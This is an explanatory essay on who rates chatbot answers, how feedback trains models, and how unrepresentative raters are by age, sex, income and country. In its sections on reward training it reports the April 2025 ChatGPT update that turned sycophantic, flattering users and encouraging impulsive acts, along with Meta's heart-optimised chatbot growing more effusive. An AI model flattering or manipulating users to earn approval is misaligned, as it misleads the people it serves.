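# Who gives feedback to chatbots, and how representative they are

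## What counts as feedback to a chatbot, and whom could a rater represent?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer typed questions in ordinary language. The companies that build them collect people's judgements of the answers to test new versions and to train later ones. Public websites also collect such judgements and use them to rank chatbots. A rater is anyone whose judgement of an answer is recorded in one of these ways. Some raters work for pay, and some volunteer an occasional click. Others only chat, and somebody later reads their conversations for signs of pleasure or annoyance.

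Outsiders know little about who sends feedback to chatbots. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and noted that there is no freely available information on how many people send feedback through ChatGPT or on their characteristics. Claims about what "users" or "people" want from a chatbot nevertheless rest on such feedback.

Explicit feedback is a judgement that someone gives on purpose, such as a thumb, a star, a comment or a vote. Implicit feedback is a judgement that a developer infers from behaviour, such as rephrasing the question, thanking the chatbot or leaving. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction, but it is less clear in real conversations. A user who types "wrong, try again" is telling the chatbot that it made a mistake, perhaps without thinking of the developer who may read the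 message.

### The routes from rater to developer

The most familiar way to give a chatbot feedback is to press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe how ChatGPT users in 2023 could press a thumb and add a comment, or ask for a second answer and mark it as better, worse or the same. Only people who had already asked the chatbot a question could do this. The company that runs the chatbot holds the feedback, along with other data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the entire conversation may be used for training, even if the user has opted out of training in general. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, stores the conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it. Google (2025), in a privacy notice for Gemini, listed language,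 device type and location among the data it keeps with conversations its reviewers have read. None of the three notices lists age, sex or schooling as part of the record. Removing the user's ID protects the user's privacy but makes it harder to find out later how many ratings came from the same person.

Sometimes the company asks users for feedback. In AI Studio, Google's site for software developers, users occasionally see two answers to one question and are asked to choose between them, though they don't have to. According to Google's *Feedback*, the company then records the conversation, both answers, the choice and technical details such as the model's settings. Because the company decides when to ask, these choices probably depend less than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings do on whether an answer was unusually good or bad enough to make someone react.

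Comparison arenas are public websites where visitors see answers from two unnamed models (a model is the trained system behind a chatbot) and vote for the better one. One of them, Arena, is open to anyone and sets no limit on how often a person votes, according to its *FAQ*. Only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count towards the ranking. Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) says the service is not meant for people under 18. The company logs each visitor's device, language settings and approximate location, and it holds age and country for visitors who supply them. It may share votes and other personal information with the models' developers. It also publishes some of the votes, with the questions and the pairs of models, so outsiders can study how people voted but learn little about who they were.

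With paid rating, the company or a contractor chooses the raters, instructs them and keeps what they produce. The recruiter can ask for age, sex and country and turn people away to get a better mix. Cooper and Zafiroglu screened participants in a similar way for part of their survey. They recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and admitted only fluent English speakers with a good record on earlier tasks. But knowing more about the raters does not settle whose taste they express. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta object that trained annotators apply guidelines which researchers wrote, and that their verdicts may differ from those of everyday users.

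Implicit feedback can draw on the widest pool because users don't have to press anything. Han and colleagues mention several possible signals, including whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message and whether the user returns the next day. The developer holds the chat logs and sets rules about whose it may use. OpenAI may train on individual users' chats unless they opt out, but it excludes temporary chats and, by default, everything from business customers. Anthropic uses ordinary chats from people who have allowed it, along with some that its safety checks have flagged. Some other developers offer no way to opt out, according to Stanford HAI's *Be careful what you tell your AI chatbot*.

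Researchers without access to company logs rely on published collections of real conversations. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched two of these, WildChat and LMSYS, for users' reactions. Training a model on what users asked for in their reactions, and not only on whether they seemed pleased, improved its performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Usable reactions are also scarce. Sharma and colleagues cite a count of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4 percent contained any feedback. Reading conversations therefore widens the pool of possible raters, but not everyone in it expresses a judgement.

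### How judgements train a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick one. Engineers then train a second program, the reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts the raters' picks. In the common Bradley–Terry form, if two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88 percent. Raters can also judge answers one at a time, in which case the reward model predicts the chance of a thumbs-up. In the last stage, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

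Meta's experiment shows that rare feedback can change a chatbot for many users. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold an answer to give it a heart, and they did so for roughly one message in a thousand. (Han and colleagues call the heart an implicit signal, although people give it on purpose.) The team built a million training examples, each with the recent conversation, the chatbot's answer and a label for heart or no heart, but nothing describing the user. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10 percent so that the reward model had enough to learn from. When the team gave the heart score its heaviest weight and tested the resulting chatbot on live users, hearts rose by 28 percent. The chatbot also became more effusive, and the share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent, because users had tended to give hearts when a conversation was ending.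 These changes affected everyone assigned to that version, including people who had never given a heart.

Something similar reached the general public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) disclosed that the update had included "an additional reward signal" made from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, and their thumbs ratings, choices between paired answers and patterns of use were encouraging. OpenAI launched the update even though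 some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can therefore influence both how a model behaves and whether the company releases it, which is reason enough to ask who gives them. The episode is weaker evidence about whether other raters would have produced a better model. A perfectly representative sample of humanity might also have rewarded flattery. OpenAI published nothing about who had given the ratings, so the question remains open.

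### From everyone affected to the few who rate often

The people a chatbot affects form roughly nested groups. The widest is everyone affected, including children and people who have never opened a chatbot but receive letters, school marks or medical advice that somebody prepared with one. Then come the adult public, the users, the users who have ever rated an answer, and the few who rate often. Any of these could be the target population, the group a set of ratings is supposed to represent. Chasalow and Levy (2021) insist in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that people who call a process representative have to specify whom it represents, and that the answer is seldom obvious.

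A coverage gap is the part of the target population that has no chance of giving feedback. If the target is the adult public, the gap includes every adult who does not use the product. The gap is smaller if the target is only the product's users, but it may not disappear. For example, a company that excludes business accounts from training gets little feedback from people who use its chatbot only at work.

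Self-selection occurs when people have the chance to give feedback and decide for themselves whether to take it, so those who rate may differ from those who do not. But some people have a feedback button in front of them and make no decision about it because they don't know it is there. Among the 78 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had not used ChatGPT's feedback features, about a third said they did not know the option existed, which was the most common reason given.

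Unequal activity over-counts some people rather than losing them. If someone rates a hundred answers, each of those ratings affects the reward model as much as a rating from someone who rated only one, unless the company caps or reweights them.

In an imaginary town of 1,000 people, 800 are adults, and 200 of those adults are 65 or older. For simplicity, only adults use the chatbot in this example.

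| Group | People | Aged 65 or over | Share aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Adults | 800 | 200 | 25% |
| Users | 400 | 50 | 12.5% |
| Users who ever rate | 80 | 5 | 6% |
| Users who rate often | 5 | 0 | 0% |

Over a year, the 75 occasional raters each give four thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, for a total of 300. The five frequent raters each give 140, for a total of 700. The 200 older residents contribute 20 ratings, all from the five of them who ever rate, so each frequent rater contributes seven times as many ratings as all the older residents combined.

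Suppose that every rating is a vote for either long or short answers, and that the five enthusiasts like long answers while the other 75 raters like short ones. Long answers would win by 700 ratings to 300, even though 75 of the 80 raters prefer short ones. The company could fix this by counting each rater once. But older people would still make up only 6 percent of the raters, compared with 25 percent of the town's adults, and the 150 older residents who have never used the chatbot would still have no say.

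A lopsided set of raters distorts the result only when the characteristic on which it is lopsided is correlated with what people prefer. If the older residents had liked long answers as much as the enthusiasts did, the five heavy raters would have served them well. Whether there is such a correlation has to be measured case by case.

### Likeness and authority

Raters can be "representative" in two senses: they can resemble the population on the characteristics that matter, or they can be entitled to speak for everyone else. Raters who matched a town's residents in every respect would be representative in the first sense but not necessarily in the second, which political theorists have long debated.

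Chasalow and Levy describe a case from American farming in which people represented a group without having to be typical of it. In 1862 a farming magazine asked its readers in every town to confer and select a man of good judgement to report on the local crops, and the new Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. The reporters were chosen for their judgement, and in the magazine's plan by their neighbours, so they did not need to resemble other farmers. By the 1920s the reports had proved inaccurate, and the department began asking farmers only about their own farms. Each farmer now served as an example of many others and so had to resemble them, and the department eventually turned to random sampling. The changes were meant to improve accuracy, but the department lost its long relationship with volunteers who had taken part year after year.

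A user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down lacks both qualifications for representing other people, since nobody chose her for her judgement or drew her at random. Paid raters can resemble the people they stand for more closely if the recruiter selects them carefully, but they answer to the company that pays them, not to the people they resemble.

Arena tells its visitors that the more they vote, "the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes". More votes do make the ranking more reliable, because chance matters less and a repeat with similar visitors would give nearly the same ranking. But they make it more representative only if they come from people the site had been missing. Extra votes from regular visitors just make the ranking a more precise measure of what those visitors prefer.

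## How closely do chatbot users resemble the public?

Only a chatbot's users can press its thumbs-up button, so any group missing among the users will also be missing among the raters. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of a large study from September 2025, described ChatGPT's adoption as "resembling the general adult population". That description is roughly accurate for sex but not for age.

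### What OpenAI knows about its users

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, uses two main kinds of evidence. The first is account records going back to ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, which include the number of messages each user sent, the country of registration and, for some users, a stated age. The second is a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. The researchers took one message from each conversation and had a language model sort the messages by topic and by whether they looked like paid work.

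The message sample excludes users who gave an age under 18, were not logged in, had a closed or banned account, or had opted out of having their chats used for training. Users who opted out can still rate responses with a thumbs up or thumbs down, so the sample leaves out some of the people who give feedback.

Business accounts are also missing, which hides much of the use of ChatGPT at work. This is a serious gap for describing everyone who uses ChatGPT, but it matters less for describing the people whose feedback shapes the model, because OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default.

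On personal accounts, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later. Work messages also grew, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew faster, from 238 million to 1.9 billion. Chatterji and colleagues attribute most of the shift to existing users changing their habits rather than to a new kind of person signing up. The questions behind a set of thumbs ratings can therefore change a good deal even when the same people give the ratings.

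### First names as a stand-in for sex

OpenAI does not record users' sex, so the team inferred it from first names. They took a separate random sample of 1.1 million accounts and looked up the names in public lists, including an international dictionary of names, American Social Security records and lists of popular Brazilian and Latin American names. They excluded accounts if the name was absent or ambiguous, or if the lists disagreed about it.

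Among the remaining accounts, about 80 percent of those active each week in the first few months after launch had typically masculine names. By June 2025, 48 percent did. These shares of accounts approximate shares of people fairly well, although one person can hold two accounts.

The discarded names could hide an imbalance, but probably not a huge one. If a third of accounts had names nobody could classify, and men held 60 percent of those, men would make up 52 percent of all accounts instead of 48. The discarded names would have to be much more heavily male to bring back anything like the early majority.

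The gender balance of ChatGPT use varies widely between countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that people with typically feminine names now account for most use worldwide. Their messages most outnumbered those from people with masculine names in countries including Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia. Use was most concentrated among people with masculine names in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. A company that pooled ratings from all countries could therefore have as many women as men overall but very little feedback from Pakistani women.

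### Young people's messages

Among ChatGPT users who had given their age, those between 18 and 25 sent about 46 percent of the messages that Chatterji and colleagues counted. This figure doesn't show what share of users they were, because young people may write more messages each. They would be 46 percent of users if they each sent as many messages as older users, but only 30 percent if they each sent twice as many.

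Stated age is also an imperfect measure. The calculation leaves out users who gave no age, and teenagers who claimed to be 18 would inflate the youngest adult group.

OpenAI has since turned the study into an ongoing public dataset called Signals. According to the documentation for the first version, OpenAI samples 100,000 messages a month from accounts with a declared adult age and adds a little random noise to the sample to protect privacy. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) presents version 3.0, which runs to September 2026. This version covers only accounts managed by individuals, and leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's programming tool. Its age charts still show shares of messages from people who stated an age.

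People under 35 still sent the largest share of ChatGPT messages in the first quarter of 2026, but the share from those over 35 was growing, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported in August that the over-35s' share had grown over the year in almost every country, and by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. Use in India is skewed much more towards young people. Users aged 18 to 24 sent just under half of messages there, and those aged 18 to 34 sent around 80 percent, according to OpenAI data reported in Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026).

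### Fast growth from a low base

By the end of July 2025, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, which Chatterji and colleagues put at nearly 10 percent of the world's adults. They warn that this is somewhat higher than the number of people, because someone who uses two email addresses, or two devices without logging in, is counted twice. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote of "more than 1 billion people" but did not say over what period. One billion is less than a fifth of the world's adults.

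Growth has been fastest in poorer countries. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, by May 2025 the growth rate in the lowest-income countries was more than four times that in the highest-income ones. By June 2026, the company was reporting that relative growth was fastest in Africa and Asia, and that more than half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic.

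Chatbot use can grow faster in poor countries than in rich ones while the gap between them widens. If use rises from 1 to 4 percent of people in a poor country and from 20 to 30 percent in a rich one, it quadruples in the poor country and grows by only half in the rich one, but the gap widens from 19 to 26 percentage points. Chatterji and colleagues also measured each country's users as a share of its internet users, which leaves out people who are offline. In a country where few people are online, ChatGPT could look popular and still reach only a small part of the population.

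Signals does divide by total population, but it publishes the result as a ranking of countries by messages per person. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, Japan rose from 43rd to 35th, Brazil from 47th to 42nd and Haiti from 91st to 82nd. The ranking doesn't show how many fewer messages per person Haiti sends than Japan, or whether a country has many light users or a few heavy ones.

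In early 2026 OpenAI listed seven countries where it does not operate: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. China alone has about a sixth of the world's people. People in these countries may well use other chatbots, but OpenAI will not receive their feedback.

### The half of Americans who never use one

A chatbot company can count only its own users, so learning about everyone else requires a survey of the public. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It questioned 5,119 adults from a standing panel, chosen to represent all adults in the United States. The answers depend on what people remember and admit, but they cover every brand of chatbot, use at work and at home, and people who have never tried one.

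They found that 49 percent of adults use chatbots at least occasionally and about half never do. If the target population is American adults, feedback from chatbot users therefore leaves out about half of it. Feedback from ChatGPT users alone leaves out more, since only 44 percent of adults use ChatGPT.

Roughly seven in ten non-users said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next twelve months, including 40 percent who said they were not at all likely to. Only 5 percent thought it highly likely. When given five possible reasons for not using chatbots, six in ten called lack of interest a major one. Concerns about privacy and accuracy came next, and less than a third gave not knowing how as a major reason. So teaching people to use chatbots would bring in only some of the half who don't use them. People who stay away because they distrust the answers would probably also judge those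 answers more severely than current users do, though the survey did not test this.

Some people who don't use chatbots still read text written by similar programs. Six in ten American adults said in the survey that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Only 49 percent use chatbots, so at least a tenth of adults must read these summaries without using a chatbot.

Chatbot users are not necessarily enthusiastic about AI. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than any other age group, but they are also the most pessimistic about it. Among them, 48 percent expect AI to harm society over the next twenty years, and 14 percent expect it to do good.

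### Differences between products

"Chatbot users" is a loose category because each company hears from its own customers. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) uses the same survey to break down the use of seven products by age.

| Share of US adults who use it | All | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |
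| Gemini | 24% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 11% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 17% | 17% | 22% | 19% | 10% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 14% | 17% | 13% | 10% |
| Claude | 6% | 10% | 9% | 4% | 1% |

An American under 30 is about three times as likely as one over 65 to use ChatGPT, but only 1.4 times as likely to use Meta AI. For Claude the ratio is around ten, though it is very uncertain because the older group's share is only 1 percent after rounding. The hearts that Meta collected and the thumbs that Anthropic collects are therefore drawn from user populations of quite different ages. Equal shares of men and women use ChatGPT, but 22 percent of men and 13 percent of women use Copilot.

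People also use different chatbots for different work. Chatterji and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which 33 percent of work-related Claude conversations concerned programming. On ChatGPT, technical help of every kind, including mathematics and data analysis, made up just over 10 percent of work-related messages in July 2025. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the types of people who use each product, so a finding about who uses ChatGPT may not hold for Claude.

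### Users set against adults

Rates of use make it possible to compare chatbot users with the public. If a group makes up a share *g* of all adults, and a fraction *r* of the group and a fraction *R* of all adults use chatbots, then the group makes up *g* × *r*/*R* of users. The ratio *r*/*R* is therefore the group's share of users divided by its share of adults, and a value of 1 means the two shares are equal. For people aged 65 or over, the ratio is 23/49, or 0.47, so their share of users is a little less than half their share of adults.

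The table applies this to the rates that Gottfried and colleagues found in 2026.

| Group of US adults | Use chatbots | Weight among users (1 = same as among adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 1.02 |
| Women | 47% | 0.96 |
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 1.35 |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% | 1.24 |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% | 0.86 |
| Aged 65 or over | 23% | 0.47 |
| Lower income | 41% | 0.84 |
| Middle income | 49% | 1.00 |
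| Upper income | 66% | 1.35 |
| White | 46% | 0.94 |
| Hispanic | 49% | 1.00 |
| Black | 49% | 1.00 |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 70% | 1.43 |
| Republican or leaning so | 49% | 1.00 |
| Democratic or leaning so | 50% | 1.02 |

Men and women are now about equally likely to use a chatbot at all, whereas two years earlier men were 11 percentage points more likely to. But 27 percent of men now use one every day, compared with 20 percent of women, so men make up about 57 percent of daily users if the population has equal numbers of men and women. Daily users have more answers to rate, so more of the ratings could come from men even though chatbot users overall are split almost evenly by sex. Supporters of the two parties use chatbots at almost the same rate.

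Pew Research Center's *Adults under 50 are most likely to use chatbots* (2026) compares its new figures with those from 2024, when 55 percent of adults under 30 and 12 percent of those 65 or over used chatbots. Use has since risen by 11 points in both groups, so the gap between them is still 43 points. But that rise nearly doubled the number of older users and increased the number of young ones by only a fifth, which brought the age make-up of users closer to that of the public. The weight of people 65 or over among users rose from 0.36 to 0.47. Pew changed the wording of its question between the two surveys, so the exact size of the change is doubtful, but older people are clearly still the most underrepresented group.

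Upper-income adults in the United States are 1.6 times as likely as lower-income adults to use a chatbot. For education, Chatterji and colleagues cite earlier surveys in the United States and Denmark that found more use among people with degrees. Their own data compare how users with different levels of education use the chatbot. Work was the subject of 48 percent of messages from users with some graduate education, against 37 percent from those without a bachelor's degree. These figures come from a subset of users whose education could be found in public sources, and such people may be unusual in other ways.

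A weight of 1 in the table shows only that a group is present in the right proportion. Its members who use chatbots may still differ from those who don't, and this matters most where use is rare. Fewer than a quarter of Americans over 65 use a chatbot, and only 6 percent of that age group feel very or extremely confident doing so. Any ratings a company might receive from older people come from the minority who use chatbots, and they may prefer different answers from those who don't.

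## Who presses thumbs up or thumbs down?

Chatbot users rate very few of the answers they get. The evidence on who gives these ratings is thin, but it suggests that they come mostly from a minority of frequent users who already know something about AI, rather than from a fair cross-section of users.

### How rare a rating is

One of the few published rates of chatbot feedback comes from *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), which studied Cider Chat, an assistant that answers programming questions for Google's own software developers. The study used nine weeks of logs from spring 2025 and randomly sampled 372 developers who had made more than ten requests. These developers sent about 36,000 messages in some 6,300 conversations. They pressed thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 answers (0.6 percent), in about 120 conversations (2 percent).

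The roughly 200 ratings appeared in about 120 conversations. Each conversation belongs to one developer, so at most about 120 of the 372 developers rated anything, and at least two-thirds rated nothing in the nine weeks. If the ratings had been spread at random among the 36,000 answers, they would have appeared in nearly 200 conversations, so some developers must have rated several answers in the same conversation.

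Google's developers are not typical chatbot users, and the sample leaves out roughly the less active half of them, because the researchers based their ten-request threshold on the median. Newcomers might rate responses less often than regulars because they haven't noticed the buttons, or more often because they are trying everything out. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate of feedback to people's reluctance to interrupt their work, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

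Rates elsewhere are similarly low. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports feedback from a public website where people upload a research paper and a language model writes comments on it, each of which the user can like or dislike. Across 1,360 reviews, users liked 1.5 percent of the comments and disliked 1.0 percent. Together, that is one comment in forty, about four times the rate at Google. To protect privacy, the team kept no information about users beyond their feedback, so they could only guess that most were researchers. The hearts that Meta collected were even rarer, at roughly one message in a thousand.

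All these rates are shares of answers, and the share of people who have ever rated an answer can be much higher. If a person rates each answer with the same probability *q*, the chance that they have rated at least one of *n* answers is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 0.6 percent, that chance is 6 percent after ten answers, 45 percent after a hundred and almost 100 percent after a thousand. Heavy users will therefore be overrepresented among people who have ever rated an answer, even if they are no more likely than others to rate any given answer.

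Differences in people's willingness to rate answers probably matter too. The average developer in Google's sample received about 97 answers. If all the developers had been equally active and equally willing to rate, a little over 40 percent would have rated at least one answer, but at most 32 percent did. Uneven use could explain some or all of the gap, but so could a group of habitual raters alongside a larger group who never rate answers.

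Companies with consumer chatbots sometimes publish a percentage that is easy to mistake for the share of users who give feedback. In February 2023, a week after adding AI answers to its search engine Bing, Microsoft announced "71% of you giving the AI-powered answers a thumbs up". This is much more likely to be the share of ratings that were thumbs up than the share of searchers who gave one, though Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023) reported it in its headline as 71 percent of searchers. If searchers had rated one answer in a hundred, about seven of every thousand answers would have received a thumbs up, three a thumbs down and 990 no rating.

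### A survey that went looking for raters

Counts of ratings reveal little about who gave them. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's launch, Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 of its users.

| Characteristic | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Men | 63% |
| Women | 35% |
| Aged 18–24 | 42% |
| Aged 25–34 | 35% |
| Living in Europe, apart from the United Kingdom | 55% |
| Living in Africa | 16% |
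| Living in the United Kingdom | 10% |
| Used ChatGPT at least weekly | 72% |
| Had used AI or data science tools in earnest before ChatGPT | 41% |
| Had formal training in AI or data science | 27% |
| Worked, or had worked, in the field | 21% |

More than three-quarters were under 35, and a fifth had professional experience in AI or a related field. People in Asia and the Americas together made up no more than 12 percent.

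Of these respondents, 84 percent had used at least one of ChatGPT's feedback features. Three-quarters had pressed thumbs up or thumbs down, 63 percent had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29 percent had written a comment. Among those who had pressed thumbs up or down, 53 percent said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. At Google, users rated something in only 2 percent of conversations.

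Different tools and faulty memories may explain part of that gap, but the 84 percent is the result of recruitment that sought out people who had given feedback. Cooper posted *Have you submitted feedback about ChatGPT?* on the forum of Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, appealing to people who had "used ChatGPT AND submitted feedback through the interface". The pair also recruited through Prolific, where they screened candidates with two questions, one about using chatbots and one about submitting feedback, and invited those they approved.

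The 84 percent is weak evidence of how common giving feedback is among ChatGPT users in general. If a share *p* of all users have given feedback, and they are *k* times as likely as other users to end up in the survey, their share of the survey will be *kp*/(*kp* + 1 − *p*). That comes to 84 percent if half of all users have given feedback and *k* is a little over 5, but also if only one user in twenty has and *k* is about 100. Recruitment aimed at raters could easily be that lopsided, so rating could be either common or rare.

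Cooper and Zafiroglu write that their data set "does not statistically represent any group", including ChatGPT users who have submitted feedback. Their own online networks and Prolific's membership influenced who answered. Their respondents were also early users. Surveys that spring found that only about 15 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT, and early adopters of a technology tend to be better educated and better off than later users. They could not correct the sample afterwards because they had no figures on the real population of raters.

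The survey is more useful for comparing respondents with one another. Daily users were more likely than others to have given thumbs ratings, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.17 for the first and 0.15 for the second. For a yes-or-no outcome, the square of V is the share of variation that the other characteristic accounts for, so frequency of use accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in who had given thumbs ratings.

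Raters can differ considerably from other users even when V is small. If a behaviour is rare, V can be tiny even though one group does it much more than another. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are newcomers and half are experienced, and that 1 percent of the newcomers and 3 percent of the experienced users ever rate an answer. V would be only 0.07, less than half the value Cooper and Zafiroglu found, yet experienced users would make up three-quarters of the raters.

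Comparing raters with non-raters is also difficult because nearly everyone in the sample is a rater. The few respondents who had given no feedback had still agreed to answer a questionnaire about chatbots, and many had come from AI forums or Prolific. They may have resembled raters more than ordinary users who give no feedback do, which would make the associations look weaker than they are.

The kinds of feedback people gave varied little between demographic groups, except that region was moderately associated with writing comments (a V of 0.19). So the 63 percent figure for men describes who answered the survey and isn't evidence that men are more inclined to press thumbs up or thumbs down. Most of ChatGPT's early users were also men.

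The 152 people who wrote comments most often said their main motive was to contribute to AI development, followed by wanting to give feedback on their own particular use and to report faults. Social or ethical concerns came last among the listed motives. Only 11 percent recalled a follow-up message or an update from OpenAI, and nearly half had no view on whether the company had dealt with their reason for writing. Enthusiasts who want AI to get better may keep commenting without a reply, but people who mainly want a reply or a fix have little reason to.

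### Half a million ratings of Claude

Anthropic has published a much larger body of ratings, though for a different purpose. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines whether conversations with Claude could undermine people's grasp of reality or their control over their own decisions, and whether such conversations were becoming more common. The study used conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary chats. Its history of how people use Claude therefore relies on raters to stand in for all users.

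The team sampled 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025. In the last three months of 2024, between 73 and 76 percent of the ratings were thumbs up. That share then rose, and from July 2025 it stayed between 81 and 84 percent.

The sample contains 42,857 ratings, give or take two, from every month but the last, for which the data are incomplete. The counts are this even because the researchers stratified the sample by month, meaning that they took the same number of ratings from each, and 600,000 ratings divided by fourteen months is 42,857. The true number of ratings could have doubled or halved over the year without changing these counts.

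The quotas also affect the overall approval rate of 79.8 percent, because they give each full month equal weight. Approval was higher in late 2025 than in late 2024, so if people also rated Claude more often in late 2025, the true share of thumbs up across all ratings would be higher than 79.8 percent.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues warn that people who give thumbs ratings are a self-selected group who may differ systematically from other users. People may also be more inclined to rate an answer that was notably helpful or bad. The team therefore advises against comparing rates in the thumbs data directly with rates in ordinary conversations. They consider trends within the thumbs data informative, but are cautious about what causes those trends.

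The share of rated conversations in which the user seemed vulnerable, for example because of a personal crisis, rose over the year. Users might have become more vulnerable, although the researchers think this unlikely, or more willing to confide in a chatbot. The people giving ratings might also have changed. The researchers point out that as models improve, users have fewer basic failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of those rated. Software development was the largest subject among the rated conversations, and its share did fall.

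To illustrate, suppose that in one month programmers give 600 ratings, 400 of them thumbs up, and people discussing personal matters give 400, 350 of them thumbs up. Overall approval is 75 percent. Then a better model prevents 100 of the programmers' thumbs down, and nothing else changes. Approval rises to 83 percent, about as much as it rose for Claude, with no increase in the number of thumbs up. The share of ratings that come from personal conversations also rises, from 40 to 44 percent, though the people having those conversations behave as they did before.

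Unhappy users may also leave, and people who have left cannot rate later answers. Nam and colleagues found a faint sign of this at Google, where developers whose messages had been more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next (a correlation of 0.15). If the same happens with Claude, approval could rise only because users who would have pressed thumbs down have left. The published Claude data cannot be used to separate this effect from improvement in the answers.

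Among rated conversations, those that a classifier flagged for moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions got a larger share of thumbs up than average. But the share was well below average when users appeared to have already acted or made judgments in ways that were not true to themselves, and these users often showed signs of regret.

User ratings of Claude are far more numerous than Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey responses but include less information about the raters. The team sorted conversations by subject and by signs of vulnerability or dependence, but published no breakdown by age, country or language. The half a million ratings could have come from as many people or from a much smaller number who rate often.

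### What keeps people from giving feedback

Some people never rate an answer because they don't know they can. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, this was true of 35 percent of the 78 non-raters, though even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eleven points either way. The share among ordinary users could well be higher, because the respondents read AI forums and so have had more chances to hear about feedback than most people.

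*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examines how 32 AI products collect feedback, including ChatGPT, Gemini and shopping assistants. The study, a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay, found that feedback tools were often hard to discover, used unclear terms and gave little thought to how users would benefit. It describes user feedback as "potentially more representative" than the verdicts of trained annotators. Poor design probably makes the people who give ratings less representative than users as a whole, because regular users are more likely than occasional visitors to notice a small icon.

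In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what happens when a conversation with a chatbot goes wrong. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included school teachers, retired people and house-helpers, had little experience of using chatbots for complex tasks. The interviews were mostly about corrections people type, such as "make it shorter", rather than thumbs ratings.

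The researchers identified four barriers. The first is common ground. When the chatbot loses track of the task, people grow tired of restating it and start a new chat or do the work themselves. The second, verifiability, is the difficulty of checking whether an answer is right or whether the chatbot has incorporated a correction. The third, communication, is the trouble people have putting a complaint into words. One participant knew what they wanted but lacked "the right adjectives". The fourth, informativeness, is that people often give the chatbot too little information to act on, as when they simply type "try again".

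Pressing thumbs up or thumbs down avoids some of these obstacles because users don't have to write an explanation. This may be one reason why far more of Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents had pressed thumbs than had written comments. A button should be easier than a comment box for people who find it hard to express themselves in writing, or who use a product in a language they speak poorly, so developers who read only the comments would hear disproportionately from articulate users.

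An answer is hard to rate for someone who cannot tell whether it is correct. One experienced user told Sharma and colleagues about withholding feedback while still learning from the chatbot's response. Another judged long answers by "more of a gut check" than a line-by-line reading. People who know a subject may therefore be more willing to rate answers about it, while those who depend most on the chatbot's knowledge may give no rating or rate how convincing the answer sounds. No one has measured how strong this effect is for thumbs ratings.

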